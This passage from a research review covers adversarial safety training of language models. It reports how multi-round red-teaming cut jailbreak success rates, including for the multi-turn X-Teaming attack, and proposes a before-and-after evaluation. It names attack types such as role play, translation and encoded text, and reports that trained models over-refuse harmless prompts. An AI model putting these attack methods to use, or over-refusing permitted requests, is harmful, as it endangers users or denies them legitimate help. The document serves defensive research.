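Zephyr's MT-Bench score barely changed with MTSA (6.76 to 6.78) but fell to 6.46 with MART. The evidence on over-refusal is contradictory. Zephyr's XSTest score, where lower is better, improves from 0.283 to 0.231 in the results table, but the text reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal.

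### One round or several?

After each round of training, a developer can attack the new model, collect the attacks that still work and train on those. Two of the studies measured the effect of each round on attacks that were not in the training data.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE, average StrongREJECT score | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| MTSA, ActorAttack success on Zephyr | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
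| MTSA, RedQueen success on Zephyr | 57.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 19.5% |

The first round produced between 57% and 70% of the total improvement, but the later rounds were still worthwhile. The later rounds also gave the models more training, and neither study compared three rounds with one longer round using the same amount of data, so some of the later improvement might have happened without fresh attacks. Markasserithodi and colleagues report the losses on MT-Bench and XSTest only for CHASE's first round, so the losses that accompanied the lower scores in rounds two and three are unknown.

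Zheng and colleagues' system, ReSI, changes the training method from round to round as well as the attacks. It works as follows:

1. Three automated methods attack the current model, starting from WildJailbreak prompts, and the system keeps the successful attacks.
2. The system tests combinations of attacks and training methods in short trials, typically with 512 attacks from each source.
3. It trains fully with the most promising combinations and adjusts them if a model becomes less useful.
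4. It accepts the safest new model, provided that instruction following and answers to harmless prompts are each no more than three percentage points below the original model's.

The process stops when no new model passes. In one round, a version of Qwen3.6 followed 92% of a small set of instructions, down from 98% for the original model, so the system rejected it. Further reinforcement learning raised this to 96% and made the model safer, and the system accepted the new version.

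The main unseen attack was X-Teaming, in which several models plan and carry out conversations of up to seven turns. It can try up to ten plans for each request, and one fully harmful reply counts as a success. MMLU-Pro is a benchmark of exam questions.

| Model | Accepted rounds | X-Teaming success, before | After | MMLU-Pro, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5% | 17.0% | 85.7% | 84.9% |
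| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 100% | 27.7% | 73.4% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.7% | 37.7% | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8% | 43.4% | 77.1% | 79.4% |

After training, X-Teaming's average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The attack succeeded 56.69% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of four leading models tested for comparison. This is strong evidence that training can help current models resist a conversational attack not included in their training, though each result comes from a single training run.

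The training mixtures varied widely. DeepSeek's first two rounds each used 5,447 harmful prompts and 1,273 harmless ones. Its last round used 8,400 examples: 2,381 harmful prompts, 4,339 harmless ones and 1,680 general tasks. The best proportion of harmless examples evidently depends on the model and what it has already learned.

ReSI provides less evidence about repeated rounds, because Zheng and colleagues give benchmark results only for the final models. Safin-1 had one accepted round and improved the least, but it started as the most resistant of the four. On Qwen, a rival method called MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender together, matched ReSI's X-Teaming result exactly. On DeepSeek, MAGIC barely helped, and attacks still succeeded 97.5% of the time after training.

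### Human-written or machine-written prompts?

No 2026 study appears to have compared training on equal numbers of human-written and machine-written red-team prompts. The closest, *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026), compared automatically generated training data with about 70,000 examples prepared under human supervision.

The study used four small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and first removed their existing safety training. An automated system then found prompts that worked on each model and built pairs of answers from that model's own replies. On prompts designed to get unsafe answers, models trained on these pairs scored 17.1% better for safety than models trained on the human-supervised data, but 6.75% worse for helpfulness. The automated method used between an eleventh and a sixth as much data.

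The automated data targeted each model's current weaknesses and used the model's own answers, while the human-supervised data was the same for every model. These advantages don't depend on who wrote the prompts. The automated system also started from public collections that include BeaverTails, whose prompts come largely from Anthropic's human attackers. The study is therefore better evidence for targeting a model's weaknesses than for replacing human prompts.

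In a similar comparison in the 2024 WildJailbreak experiments, a model trained on older public safety data, including data from Anthropic, answered 66.0% of plain harmful requests, compared with 59.1% for a model trained with no safety examples and 3.1% for one trained on WildJailbreak. The researchers blamed the answers in the older data rather than the prompts. Annotators had only marked those answers as better than an alternative, so many may have been poor examples to copy.

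*Qwen-Scope* (2026) compares equal amounts of two kinds of safety data, but both are machine-made. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares human and machine-made data, but for general fine-tuning, not red-team prompts. A fair test of human against machine-written red-team prompts would use equal numbers of each on the same topics, with answers from the same source. The two sets should also succeed about equally often against the original model, or the test might only measure which set was harder.

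### A before-and-after check

A team can check its safety training with a fairly simple experiment. Suppose the team has attacks that use role play, persuasion, translation and encoded text.

1. **Hold out whole attack types.** Train on role play and persuasion, and save translation and encoded text for testing. Keep the test requests separate too, so that no test prompt shares a seed with a training prompt.
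2. **Prepare matching prompts.** Take 200 harmful requests and write each one plainly, in a disguise used in training and in a held-out disguise. Do the same for 200 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
3. **Test both models.** Send the same prompts to the model before and after training, with the same settings and the same judge.
4. **Add a control.** Train another copy on the general examples alone, to see what changes without any safety data.

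The team shouldn't choose test prompts because they worked on the old model. Some of those prompts would have succeeded by luck and might fail on a second try even without new training, which would make the new model look safer than it is. This problem may have inflated Llama 2's 90% rejection rate.

Here are some invented results:

| Prompts | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | Unsafe answers | 4% | 1% |
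| Harmful, disguise used in training | Unsafe answers | 60% | 3% |
| Harmful, held-out disguise | Unsafe answers | 55% | 35% |
| Plain harmless | Refusals | 5% | 6% |
| Harmless, disguise used in training | Refusals | 7% | 38% |
| Harmless, held-out disguise | Refusals | 8% | 30% |

The average across the three harmful groups falls from 40% to 13%, which hides how often the held-out disguises still work. Testing only plain harmless prompts would miss nearly all of the over-refusal. The remedy would be to add harmless prompts that use the training disguises and repeat the check.

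The team should also check that the improvement on held-out disguises isn't just chance. Unsafe answers fell from 110 to 70 out of 200. Suppose that 52 requests changed from unsafe to safe and 12 changed from safe to unsafe. An approximate 95% margin of error for the change is

1.96 × √(52 + 12 − (52 − 12)² / 200) / 200 = 0.073

so the fall is 20 percentage points, give or take about 7.

This margin accounts for the choice of requests but not the choice of attack types. In the CHASE test, the change on the same JailbreakBench requests ranged from a 75% fall for AutoDAN to a near tripling for translation. A team that has the resources should therefore repeat the training several times, holding out a different attack type each time.

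The team should also attack the trained model with new prompts, since stored prompts can't adapt to it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how researchers did this with *Rainbow Teaming*, an automated search for varied attacks. They trained Llama 2 on prompts from the search, then ran the search again on the new model. A team could do the same with human attackers by giving them equal time with the old and new models and not telling them which is which.
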